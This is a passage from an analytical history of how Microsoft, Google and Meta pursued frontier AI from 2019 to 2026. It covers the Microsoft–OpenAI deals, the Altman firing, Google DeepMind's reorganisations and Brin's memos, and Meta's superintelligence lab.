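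Scott also wanted what he called a "frontier AI workload" for Azure. Google's engineers had learned to build larger machines because its researchers kept asking for them, but Azure had no such customer. OpenAI's demand for chips had made it an expensive nuisance in 2018, but by 2019 that demand was a reason to want it as a customer. Within six months of the deal, the two companies had built their first AI supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as the one that had taken Microsoft half a year to train.

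Hood's reasons were financial. On 14 July she wrote that OpenAI's cap on profits was "larger than 90% of public companies", presumably meaning their market value, and so was neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to earn far more from OpenAI's spending on Azure than from the capped return on the shares.

### Google, Amazon or AGI

Fear of Google is by far the best supported of the three motives. Scott described it in detail, the board heard about it, and Nadella gave it to Hood as his reason. It also explains the timing. Amazon had been a threat since 2015, but Microsoft learned how far behind Google it was only when it tried to train BERT.

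Microsoft courted OpenAI in 2016 because it feared Amazon, and that fear probably also explains some of what it asked for in 2019. Exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's computing ruled out Zander's worst case for as long as they lasted. Hood's interest in Azure revenue is also consistent with this fear, though a cloud company would want a large customer even without competition from Amazon.

There is little sign in the emails that belief in AGI moved Microsoft. In the announcement of July 2019, Altman said that creating AGI would be the most important technological development in human history. Nadella spoke of democratising AI while keeping safety at the centre. Both were addressing the public. In private, the two senior technologists who had discussed AGI in 2018 had both dismissed the idea that it was close, and the legible parts of Scott's 2019 email are about data centres, search quality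 and Gmail. (Lawyers blacked out most of the exhibit's four pages, and he may have written about AGI there.)

Nadella testified that he and Scott drove the decision after concluding that OpenAI's approach, based on transformers and large language models, was more promising than others. That was a bold technical judgement for 2019, and a good one, but someone could make it while expecting only excellent search and office software. Nadella has since said he did not expect a hundredfold return when he invested the $1 billion.

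### What Microsoft got for $13 billion

Microsoft invested in OpenAI three times in less than four years. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, described the main contracts in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), but withheld many details at the companies' request. The table combines the CMA's account with GeekWire's.

| Date | Sum | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion, with an option for another $1 billion | Exclusive supply of cloud computing; a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology; sole responsibility for commercialising it; a right to appoint a director of the non-profit, which Microsoft never used |
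| March 2021 | Up to $2 billion, not public until January 2023 | Some rights for OpenAI to sell the technology itself; the same unused right to a director |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | Exclusive cloud supply and an exclusive licence, with exceptions that included AGI; no right to a director; a term of about eight years, to 2030 |

Microsoft had no board seat, but the first agreement gave it an effective veto over OpenAI merging, dissolving or changing its structure. These decisions needed the approval of OpenAI's limited partners, whose votes depended on how much each had invested, and Microsoft had put in 85% of the money. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who worked on the deals, testified that Microsoft had never refused a request. Microsoft told the CMA that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019.

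In September 2020, after reports that Microsoft had exclusively licensed GPT-3, Musk tweeted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Nadella told colleagues the next month that they should consider Musk's view. Microsoft and OpenAI soon grew closer anyway. In February 2021, during talks over the second investment, Altman wrote that he preferred to "make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can".

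In 2022, the goal that people at OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue, according to notes that Mira Murati, then a senior executive there, made at the time. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Scott needed to see that figure before they could justify investing up to $10 billion more. Documents that Kahn saw put OpenAI's projected 2022 revenue at just under $30 million and its loss at $544.5 million. If the target was for that year's sales, OpenAI fell far short of it but still received the investment.

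By then Nadella had begun to worry about OpenAI itself. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared the $10 billion investment, he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. Microsoft would be supplying the machines for OpenAI's software, much as IBM had built a personal computer in the early 1980s and let Microsoft supply its operating system. Other firms copied IBM's machine, customers came to care more about the software, and much of the profit went to Microsoft.

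The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* concludes from this email that Microsoft invested because it feared for its survival. The email does not fit that conclusion well, because a company afraid of depending on a supplier has a good reason not to give it another $10 billion. Nadella's worry resembled Gates's 2019 argument for building the technology in-house.

In court testimony on 11 May 2026, reported by GeekWire, Nadella called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for itself. He said Microsoft was outsourcing much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", so he wanted to be sure that it had rights to what OpenAI invented and kept building its own knowledge. The exclusive licence would have helped secure those rights, though it had an exception for AGI.

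The companies began negotiating the third investment in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot's success cannot have been Microsoft's original reason for investing again. Much of the $10 billion took the form of computing capacity in Microsoft's own Azure data centres, according to two people familiar with the deal cited in a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2023).

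At the trial, Musk's lawyer produced a January 2023 memo in which Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the board about a $92 billion return. That was the most the investment's terms allowed Microsoft to earn, so it is poor evidence of how much Smith expected. After OpenAI's first investors got their capital back, Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it recovered its $13 billion, and then 49% until it had made a profit of $92 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls the figure a target, and The Next Web treats it as proof of what the deal was for, but Kahn had found it in the investment's terms three years earlier.

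The cap does give an idea of how large a success the negotiators thought worth writing into a contract. Leaving aside what OpenAI owed its first investors, its total profits would have to reach

$13 billion ÷ 0.75 + $92 billion ÷ 0.49 ≈ $205 billion

before Microsoft hit the limit. Microsoft's own pre-tax profit over the previous 12 months was $85 billion, so OpenAI would have had to earn about two and a half years' worth of Microsoft's profits. That was a wild ambition for a company losing half a billion dollars a year, but a very successful software company could manage it without AGI. A footnote in the memo had the figure growing by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. Nadella told the court that the return could just as easily have been zero.

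Wetter testified that Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI, including data centres and hosting, would exceed $100 billion by June 2026. The partnership had brought in about $9.5 billion in direct revenue by March 2025.

### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman. Murati, the board's choice for interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman learned of it. Nadella testified that he had not known about the firing beforehand, Courthouse News reports. Scott wrote that weekend that Murati "sounded like she had been run over by a truck". In an email published by Internal Tech Emails (2026), a newsletter that reproduces court exhibits, he told colleagues that Sutskever, a board member, had been increasingly at odds with Altman.

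Microsoft had based much of its AI strategy on OpenAI, but it could not appoint the company's board, and OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave. At 7.42 on Saturday morning, Pacific time, Nadella texted Altman to say he had an idea. By that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"), which they could register on Monday morning. Microsoft planned to hire Altman and anyone who followed him.

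Nadella later confirmed that it would have cost about $25 billion to hire the staff and match their pay and the OpenAI shares they had not yet received. That was nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI over four years. Microsoft already had a licence to much of the technology, so it would have been paying mainly for the people. Nadella said in his deposition that the worst outcome would have been for them to leave and "go to our competition".

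Satya Nadella announced on Sunday night that Altman would join Microsoft. On Monday a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned, and on Tuesday morning Microsoft publicly promised a job to any who wanted one. That evening OpenAI announced Altman's return.

Before the announcement, Altman had texted Nadella, Scott and Smith about candidates for a new board. Scott replied "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, according to an unredacted copy of the messages that GeekWire obtained after Nadella testified. Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Nadella told the court that both candidates had ties to companies competing with Microsoft in AI, and that OpenAI's board could have ignored his advice.

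Musk's lawyers complained that the departing directors had known about AI safety and that Nadella's suggestions served Microsoft's financial interests. "I didn't think the challenge was safety," Nadella answered, according to California Insider. He had proposed mostly general business leaders because he wanted a board mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up". If Nadella had thought OpenAI was close to AGI, he might have been expected to want at least one safety specialist on its board.

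The CMA opened an inquiry in December 2023 into whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI, and closed the inquiry in March 2025 without finding that Microsoft had. It judged Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the November events. Altman might not have got his job back without Microsoft's offer, but the staff organised their petition themselves, and Microsoft's views on the new board were not decisive.

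## Google after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2026

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 largely because it had fallen behind Google, but by the end of 2022 Google had reason to fear OpenAI. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on the transformer design that Google researchers had published. More than a million people signed up within a week.

### The alarm of December 2022

Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, and at a staff meeting in December 2022 employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, defended the delay by citing the risk to Google's reputation. Later that month, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and that Pichai had moved several teams onto AI products. In March 2023, Pichai said he had not issued a code red himself.

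Google's managers were worried about search advertising. Microsoft added to the pressure in February 2023 by putting an OpenAI model into its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

In January 2023, The New York Times reported that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had returned to help and had reviewed the company's AI plans with its executives, who intended to launch more than 20 products that year. Google also planned to shorten its ethics reviews and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in a release. Previously, it had held back LaMDA out of caution. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

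The reported discussions in those weeks were about search, chatbots and how soon to release them. AGI does not seem to have come up.

Page seems to have played little part after those meetings, but Brin stayed involved. He had retired in 2019 to study physics in cafés, and was "spiraling" after the pandemic closed them, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was ‘spiraling’ before returning to work*. Brin told Stanford students that he went back when Google began letting small numbers of employees into the office, so his return probably began before ChatGPT. موريس (2026), in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, reports a different reason from a Financial Times interview, that Brin was unhappy with Google's stumbles after ChatGPT came out. The two accounts could both be true if Brin first came back out of boredom and ChatGPT then gave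 him urgent work. By 2023 he was in the office three or four days a week, discussing new research with staff and weighing in on some hiring.

### One lab and one family of models

Until April 2023 Google funded two separate efforts to build large language models. Google Brain had built LaMDA and a larger model called PaLM, while DeepMind had built Gopher and Chinchilla. Each lab had its own staff and its own claim on Google's chips. This was workable while the models were research projects, but it made much less sense once Google needed a single model good enough to compete with OpenAI's, because splitting the chips left each lab with less for its largest training run.

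Google merged the labs that month as Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. In a message titled *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that the merger would speed up progress and help develop more capable systems more safely. Dean became chief scientist. He and Oriol Vinyals, a DeepMind researcher, led the technical work on Gemini, a family of models meant to replace the labs' separate efforts.

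The first Gemini models came out in December 2023, and Google renamed Bard after them in February 2024. That month Gemini's image generator produced pictures of Nazi soldiers of various races, and Google stopped it from drawing people. According to Constantin's *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (2026), Hassabis responded by demanding more control and got it.

Google reorganised its AI teams twice in 2024. In April Pichai moved the remaining teams that built models into Google DeepMind, as part of changes meant "to simplify decisions and help us work better and faster", he wrote in Google's *Building for our AI future*. In October he added the team behind the Gemini app. Google's *The AI opportunity* says this move would let the people who trained the models hear sooner what users disliked, and would bring new models to the app faster.

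By the end of 2024 Hassabis ran both Google's frontier research and its chatbot. He had more power over Google's products than ever, but his lab now had to supply them. DeepMind, which had spent years asking Google for independence, was now responsible for a product that Google badly needed to succeed.

Use of the term "AGI" also spread within Google in this period. Hassabis told Google's developer conference in May 2024 that DeepMind's goal was still "building AGI", and in December Google used similar language when it launched Gemini 2.0, according to Li (2025), in *Sergey Brin says ‘final race to A.G.I. is afoot’*. Google was now describing its main AI product in terms of a goal that had belonged to DeepMind, its London subsidiary.

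In June 2025 Pichai also made Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, Google's chief AI architect. Kavukcuoglu had joined DeepMind before Google bought it and had helped lead work on the program that learned to play Atari games. He was now to lead the development of AI products and report directly to Pichai, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). He moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

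### Brin's two memos

On 26 February 2025 Brin wrote to the Gemini team that competition had "accelerated immensely and the final race to A.G.I. is afoot". He thought Google had everything it needed to win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. He recommended coming to the office at least every weekday, although Google's policy required only three days. He called 60 hours a week "the sweet spot of productivity" and warned that working more could lead to burnout. He wanted the team to write more of its code with Google's own AI, and said that AI improving itself would lead to AGI.

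Brin's memo is the clearest early sign that someone with power at Google, outside DeepMind's leadership, saw the company's work as a race to AGI. But he was asking people to work longer hours, and managers use phrases like "the final race" for that purpose whether or not they expect the race to end soon.

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which briefly overtook competing models. OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own the next month. Then Anthropic and OpenAI updated their models, and Google fell behind again, particularly in coding.

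Brin returned to the subject in an April 2026 memo: "To win the final sprint, we must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution". The Information obtained the memo, and The Decoder summarised it in *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*. "Agentic execution" means carrying out a long, multi-step task without constant help, such as reading files, working out what the user wants and writing the software. Researchers at Google thought Anthropic's tools were better at this.

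Google set up a dedicated team under Sebastian Borgeaud, who had run pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training) for its models. Brin and Kavukcuoglu were directly involved. The team focused on long programming tasks, such as writing new software from scratch. According to The Information's sources, Google was also relying more on models trained on its internal code. It could not release those models, but they could help its engineers build the next ones faster.

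The biggest difference between the two memos is that Brin asked his staff for longer hours in 2025 and for the use of AI agents in 2026. The Verge's *Sergey Brin said Google needs to catch up to Anthropic* quotes him as writing that everyone building Gemini "must be forced to use internal agents" for complicated, multi-step jobs. Google ranked teams by how much they used its internal coding tool, Jetski. This is a crude measure of progress, since a team can move up the ranking by using the tool for work that doesn't need it.

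Brin's theory changed less between the memos. In both, he treated coding as a step towards AI that could improve itself. In 2026 he added that a strong coding agent, combined with AI that could do mathematics and run experiments, might take over much of the work of AI researchers. Those systems would help build better models, which would then do more of the research.

The mathematics and the experiments matter to this argument because faster coding alone has limited effects. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time writing code. Agents that wrote all of it instantly would speed up research by at most

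1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 times,

because everything else would take as long as before. Some of the remaining time goes on waiting for experiments to run, and better code does little to shorten the wait if there are too few chips.

Google still had some way to go even in automating its coding. Its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said in February 2026 that coding agents wrote around 50% of its code. McNamee's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* reports that a month earlier Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, had put Anthropic's share at "pretty much 100%". The comparison probably overstates the gap, because Cherny had a product to promote and Google has an enormous body of older code that is very different from the public code developers usually train coding agents on.

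Other leaders at Google shared Brin's alarm. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* reported on 21 April 2026 that they were anxious about losing business customers to Anthropic and were trying to combine coding projects scattered around the company. The new team did not fix the problem quickly, and within months Google was reorganising it and changing how it trained models for coding and other office work, as Woo reports in *Google Revamps New AI Coding Strike Team Amid Struggle to Catch Up*.

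It is hard to judge the April memo's sincerity from its text alone, because the 2025 memo had reached The New York Times within two days and Brin must have known that outsiders might read this one too. How he used his influence is better evidence. In the Reuters investigation *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, Cai (2026) cites a source who said Brin had used his standing as co-founder to steer resources towards AI self-improvement. Google's computing power was scarce, so other projects presumably got less of it.

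### Google's stake in Anthropic

Google owned part of Anthropic, a company it was trying to catch. It invested about $300 million in late 2022, around the time of the alarm over ChatGPT, for a stake that the Financial Times put at roughly 10%. It agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in October 2023 and added another $1 billion in early 2025.

The terms of Google's investment in Anthropic became public in March 2025, when The New York Times obtained legal filings. Google then owned 14% of Anthropic and could own no more than 15%. It had no voting rights, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Anthropic has raised a great deal of money since then, so the percentage may well have changed. American antitrust officials had proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies, but dropped the idea that month.

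Google had far less influence over Anthropic than Microsoft had over OpenAI. Microsoft's early investment came with an effective veto over major changes and a licence to the technology. Google could not use its shares to slow Anthropic down or to put Claude, Anthropic's model, into Search.

In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs, in a cloud deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Google needed the same chips to train Gemini. Cai's sources said that areas such as coding had too little computing power because of an overall shortage and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders. Google was renting scarce chips to a competitor while its own researchers were short of them, but the deal was not necessarily the cause of the shortage, since Google also needed TPUs for its own products and other cloud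 customers.

Google's decision to invest in Anthropic and supply it with chips is easy to defend financially. Even if Anthropic's models beat Gemini, Google would own shares in the winner and earn revenue from its cloud use. A company that thought the first developer of AGI would take nearly everything might have kept the chips for itself. The deal suggests that Google's leaders were at least unsure about that, or that they valued the revenue more.

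### The reorganisation of August 2026

Google was in trouble by the summer of 2026. It had planned to release its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June, but held it back after internal tests showed the model still trailed competitors in areas such as coding. Noam Shazeer, an inventor of the transformer whom Google had brought back in 2024 through a deal with the start-up Character.AI, had left for OpenAI. According to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis, had gone to Anthropic. Several employees said publicly that they had resigned over an April agreement that let the American military use Google's technology.

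On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis announced new leadership for Google DeepMind in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu took charge of the lab. His responsibilities included Gemini model development, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app (Pichai, quoted in 9to5Google, *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role*, 2026).

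Dean left the same day, after 27 years, to found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Vinyals and two other senior Google engineers, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le, went with him. Google invested in the company and will supply its computing power. A spokesperson said that Dean's departure and Hassabis's move were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Alphabet's shares fell 4–5%.

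### A focus on AGI, or on products

Google presented Hassabis's move as a way to concentrate on AGI. "I've been working towards AGI my whole life", Hassabis wrote to staff, adding that he felt it was close and wanted time for "the big picture". Pichai said that Hassabis had described the world as "standing in the foothills of the singularity", meaning the point at which machines improve beyond human control or understanding. Pichai wrote in a memo, quoted in ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*, that the two had long been discussing a role in which Hassabis could give "his full attention" to shaping AGI's future.

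Some evidence supports this version. Two of Cai's sources said Hassabis had handed much of the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting the project in 2023, and five said Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing the models for more than a year. If so, Hassabis was giving up a job he had already mostly stopped doing. The Information went further, saying the news didn't mean much because Kavukcuoglu had been running the lab day to day.

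Others saw Google's commercial side taking over the lab. At a staff meeting on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that several non-technical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. Some employees noticed that Kavukcuoglu's new title was only senior vice president, whereas Hassabis had been chief executive. Kavukcuoglu was also closer to the people who sold AI. Before he moved to California, he had already been DeepMind's main contact with Google Cloud, and Cloud leaders expected his promotion to ease their disputes with the lab over TPUs.

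Hassabis, by contrast, had worked against some efforts that might have brought Alphabet new revenue or helped it compete, according to a 2025 Reuters report that Cai recalls. His allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. But under him DeepMind had pursued a wider range of research than its rivals, and people working for some of the departing leaders had been unusually free to study things unrelated to Gemini. Google did not immediately tell them what would happen to their projects.

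Dean explained his departure by telling The New York Times that an independent company could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, which implies that this was harder at Google. Google did invest in Discovery Loop, so it was still willing to fund some exploratory research, but it would no longer manage that work.

Both interpretations can be right, because business customers wanted coding agents more than any other product and Brin also saw them as the route to AI self-improvement. Moving people and chips from other research to Gemini's coding would look like commercialisation to someone who thinks AGI needs new scientific ideas, but like the fastest way to AGI to someone who agreed with Brin. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription company Every, wrote that Hassabis thought other research, including world models (systems that learn to predict how an environment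 will change), mattered more for his long-term goal, even if it helped Google less in the current competition.

The evidence suggests that power shifted towards products and towards Brin's idea of how to reach AGI. Kavukcuoglu got responsibility for the models and the final say on the lab's major decisions, while Hassabis got a title that concerned AGI. According to Axios, Kavukcuoglu told staff that his main concern was delivering the "ambitious Gemini roadmap as we progress toward AGI", which suggests that he sees the product plan and the AGI plan as largely the same.

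### Gemini 4 and the claim to be back

Outsiders were pessimistic about Google after the reorganisation. The research firm SemiAnalysis said in August that Gemini was finished, and that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and had no chance of regaining the lead. Gemini researchers pinned the report up at their desks for motivation.

Google then released four versions of Gemini 4 (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) in about 50 days, according to 财联社's *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026). After Gemini returned to the top of AI rankings in November, the researchers asked SemiAnalysis to withdraw its verdict.

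On 29 November Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that Google had returned to the leading group in frontier AI (이, 2026, *구글 딥마인드 수장 “AI 선두권 복귀”…AGI 개발 속도*). The claim was fair if it did not mean that Google was securely in first place. Google's new models were challenging Anthropic on industry benchmarks, but 财联社 still described Anthropic as the front-runner. It is less clear how far Google had closed the gap in coding agents that worried Brin in April.

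Kavukcuoglu also said that Google's focus on the frontier had never wavered. This is hard to reconcile with the accounts of Google's own staff, who said the company had given coding too few resources and had let its project leaders argue over them. He had reason to play down these problems, since he had overseen Gemini for most of the period in which it fell behind.

He credited the recovery partly to AI self-improvement. The claim fits the timing of Brin's campaign, because Kavukcuoglu said Google had identified the necessary investments six or seven months earlier, which would be April or May 2026. The August reorganisation probably contributed less, because Hassabis was already praising the progress on Gemini 4 in the message that announced his departure as chief executive.

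It is less clear how far the models improved themselves. Cai describes self-improvement as the point at which the technology can get better without human intervention. Kavukcuoglu said Google would never give up human oversight entirely, for fear of losing control of a superintelligence. He was presumably describing AI that does a growing share of the work while people still direct it. He gave no figure for that share or for how much it had sped up the research.

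He said reaching AGI first remained Google's "north star", although nobody had clearly defined AGI. Google also had more immediate worries. In October, Alphabet had lost about half a trillion dollars of market value in one day after investors balked at its plans to spend as much as $205 billion on AI in 2026. Kavukcuoglu was most enthusiastic about Neon, a mid-range model, because of its balance of price and performance. It had set records for daily use in the Gemini app and in Antigravity, Google's coding product, but he reportedly would not say how many people were using it.

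## Meta turns to general intelligence and superintelligence, 2013 to 2026

Facebook lost DeepMind to Google, but it was already setting up its own AI lab. In December 2013 Mark Zuckerberg hired Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and a pioneer of the neural networks that recognise images, to run what became Facebook AI Research (FAIR). LeCun wanted to find out how machines could learn to understand the world as people and animals do, and he got plenty of freedom to pursue this open-ended project. FAIR published most of its work and gave away software, including PyTorch, which many developers still use to build AI models.

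Zuckerberg's long-term project was the metaverse, a virtual world where he expected people to meet and work, and he renamed the company Meta after it in 2021. Barinka (2023) reported for Bloomberg that in June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT came out, Zuckerberg told staff that Meta's two priorities were the metaverse and putting AI into its products. Human-level AI was still more LeCun's interest than a company goal.

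### General intelligence becomes a company goal

Silicon Republic's *Meta focuses research efforts on ‘general intelligence’ AI* (2024) reports that on 18 January 2024 Zuckerberg announced Meta's long-term vision, which was to build "general intelligence, open source it responsibly and make it widely available". Axios' *Meta's "general intelligence" quest* reports that he told The Verge he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of general intelligence and cared about its breadth. The same week, LeCun said that human-level AI was far off.

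*Meta joins rivals in pursuit of human-level AI* (AFP, in Manila Bulletin, 2024) reported that Zuckerberg had chosen the goal largely to attract the best engineers. He also brought FAIR closer to the group that built Meta's AI products. *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent* (Kahn, 2024) described this as a merger intended to catch up with OpenAI.

Zuckerberg also argued that Meta's products needed general intelligence. Meta at first saw little point in teaching its language models to write code, because people were unlikely to want code from its apps. It taught them anyway because coding was an important skill for building smarter AI, according to a passage from The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg's New Goal is Creating AGI* (2024). If abilities depend on one another in this way, a company that wants a very good shopping assistant has to train a model that can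 do much more than shop, even if the company doesn't care about building a machine equal to a person.

Zuckerberg expected Meta to have about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, and the equivalent of 600,000 including its other chips. Those purchases made the announcement more credible, although Meta could also use the chips to choose which videos and advertisements to show people.

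The open-source part of the promise referred to Llama, Meta's series of language models. Meta released Llama's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a model's weights can run it on their own computers and modify it, whereas OpenAI's customers could use its main models only through OpenAI's service.

Zuckerberg's public reason for this, given in a 2024 essay quoted in Fortune (2025), was that open source would keep power from being "concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". He also had business reasons. Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so it lost little by giving them away, and it could use the improvements outside developers made. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI the way its apps depended on Apple's phones. But he didn't commit to releasing every model, saying on a podcast that year that a release might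 not be safe if AI's capabilities changed significantly.

### Llama 4 disappoints

This plan depended on developers wanting Llama, but Llama 4 disappointed many of them when it came out in April 2025. Critics accused Meta of gaming a leaderboard where people vote between unnamed models' answers, because it had entered a different version from the one it released. Meta also delayed its largest new model, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*. LeCun later told the Financial Times that the team had fudged its test results a little.

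In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, Meta's chief technology officer explained what had gone wrong. A lab normally has some people improving its current model while others try out methods for later ones. Meta had put everything it had into Llama 3, including the ideas it would need for the next models, and "unwittingly killed the pipeline". By the time it built Llama 4, it was behind on reasoning (training a model to work through a problem before answering) and mixture of experts (a design that saves computing by running only some parts of a large model at a time).

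Bosworth said the disappointment changed Zuckerberg's view of AI from "one of our bets" to "foundational to the entire company". If he is right, the January 2024 announcement looks less important than it sounded, because Meta's leaders went on thinking of AI as one bet among many for fifteen months after making general intelligence the company's long-term vision.

### Wang's memo and the new lab

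Soon after Llama 4 came out, Zuckerberg began asking people outside Meta for advice. One was Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies labs with human-written and human-labelled training data. The two talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position.

Zuckerberg recalled the memo's main principles in an interview summarised in *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026): Meta needed a small number of extremely good researchers and had to be willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg was already unhappy with Llama 4 and prepared to rebuild the team, so he was probably easy to persuade. He still needed someone who could get the best researchers to leave other labs.

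He chose Wang. Within five or six weeks of the call they had a deal under which Meta took 49% of Scale and Wang joined Meta, according to Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), a Chinese translation of a podcast interview with Wang. Metacast's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* puts the deal's value at $14 billion, which implies that Scale was worth about $29 billion. As in a licence-and-hire deal, Meta got a start-up's leader without a full takeover. Wang had never run a frontier-model lab, but he knew a good deal about what those labs were doing because they bought data from Scale.

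Zuckerberg did much of the other recruiting himself. He contacted hundreds of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs by email and WhatsApp for a team of about 50, and offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. VentureBeat mentions one reported offer of $1 billion. He also promised them computing power. In a July 2025 interview described in Palazzolo's *Zuckerberg Says His AI Will Solve ‘Simpler Things’ Than Its Rivals*, he implied that Meta could give each researcher more computing power than labs that were short of chips could.

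In 2024 Zuckerberg hoped that an ambitious goal would attract researchers. A year later, some of those who turned him down thought the goal of superintelligence was vague, or that Meta had little plan for reaching it beyond hiring. Others worried that Meta had reorganised its AI teams so often that nobody knew who was in charge.

Pay on that scale is strong evidence that Zuckerberg badly wanted better models, but it doesn't show why. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, took the apparent desperation as a sign that AI threatened Meta's main business more than he had realised. When people spend time with a chatbot, they have less time for the posts and videos that carry Meta's advertising.

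On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg put Meta's AI teams, including FAIR, into a new organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Wang. Meta cut about 600 jobs there in October, some of them at FAIR, and in November LeCun announced that he was leaving after 12 years to found a start-up. Meta's goal was now at least as ambitious as his, but the company was relying on language models, which he thought would never reach human-level intelligence on their own. He wanted to work on world models.

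### A $100 billion commitment

At the end of 2025 Meta had to decide how much computing capacity to pay for in 2026. Wang's team had made progress but had no finished model. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), an episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint, Zuckerberg recalled that Meta was about to write a cheque for "like $100 billion, $200 billion", though "we haven't seen the models yet". He remembered asking whether Wang was sure it would work.

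Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, had the same worry. Wang said she took him aside many times at an executive gathering in Hawaii to warn that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". She told him the model had to be good, and that if it was, "it's all good".

Zuckerberg gave his range off the cuff, as Witman notes, but Meta's published figures are of the same order of magnitude. The company spent $72.2 billion on capital projects in 2025 and expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026. Dina (2026) writes in *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* that investors could have seen the size of the commitment in Meta's cash flow statement in July.

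Meta gave the metaverse less money. Fortune (2025), citing Bloomberg, reported that Zuckerberg had reviewed the 2026 budget at his Hawaii compound in November, perhaps at the same gathering, and asked executives for cuts of 10%. Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and virtual worlds, faced a cut of up to 30%, or $4 billion to $6 billion. Capital spending was set to rise by at least $58 billion, so even the largest cut to Reality Labs would have covered only about a tenth of the increase. Most of the increase had to be funded by advertising profits or borrowing.

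The story of the cheque makes Zuckerberg and Wang look bold, and they told it on the day Meta released a model that had turned out well. Li's warning also comes from Wang's recollection, not from Li. But the risk was real, because a company has to order chips and build data centres long before it knows how good its next model will be. Meta could reduce that risk by selling spare computing power, and by July 2026 it was planning a cloud business to do so, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Meta's AI agent push is moving slower than Zuckerberg planned*.

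### "Haven't come to fruition yet"

The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. The model did well on tests but didn't match the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic. In May, Meta laid off about 10% of its staff and moved about 7,000 people into AI teams. The company had planned this reorganisation early in the year, when its executives were "super optimistic" about agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

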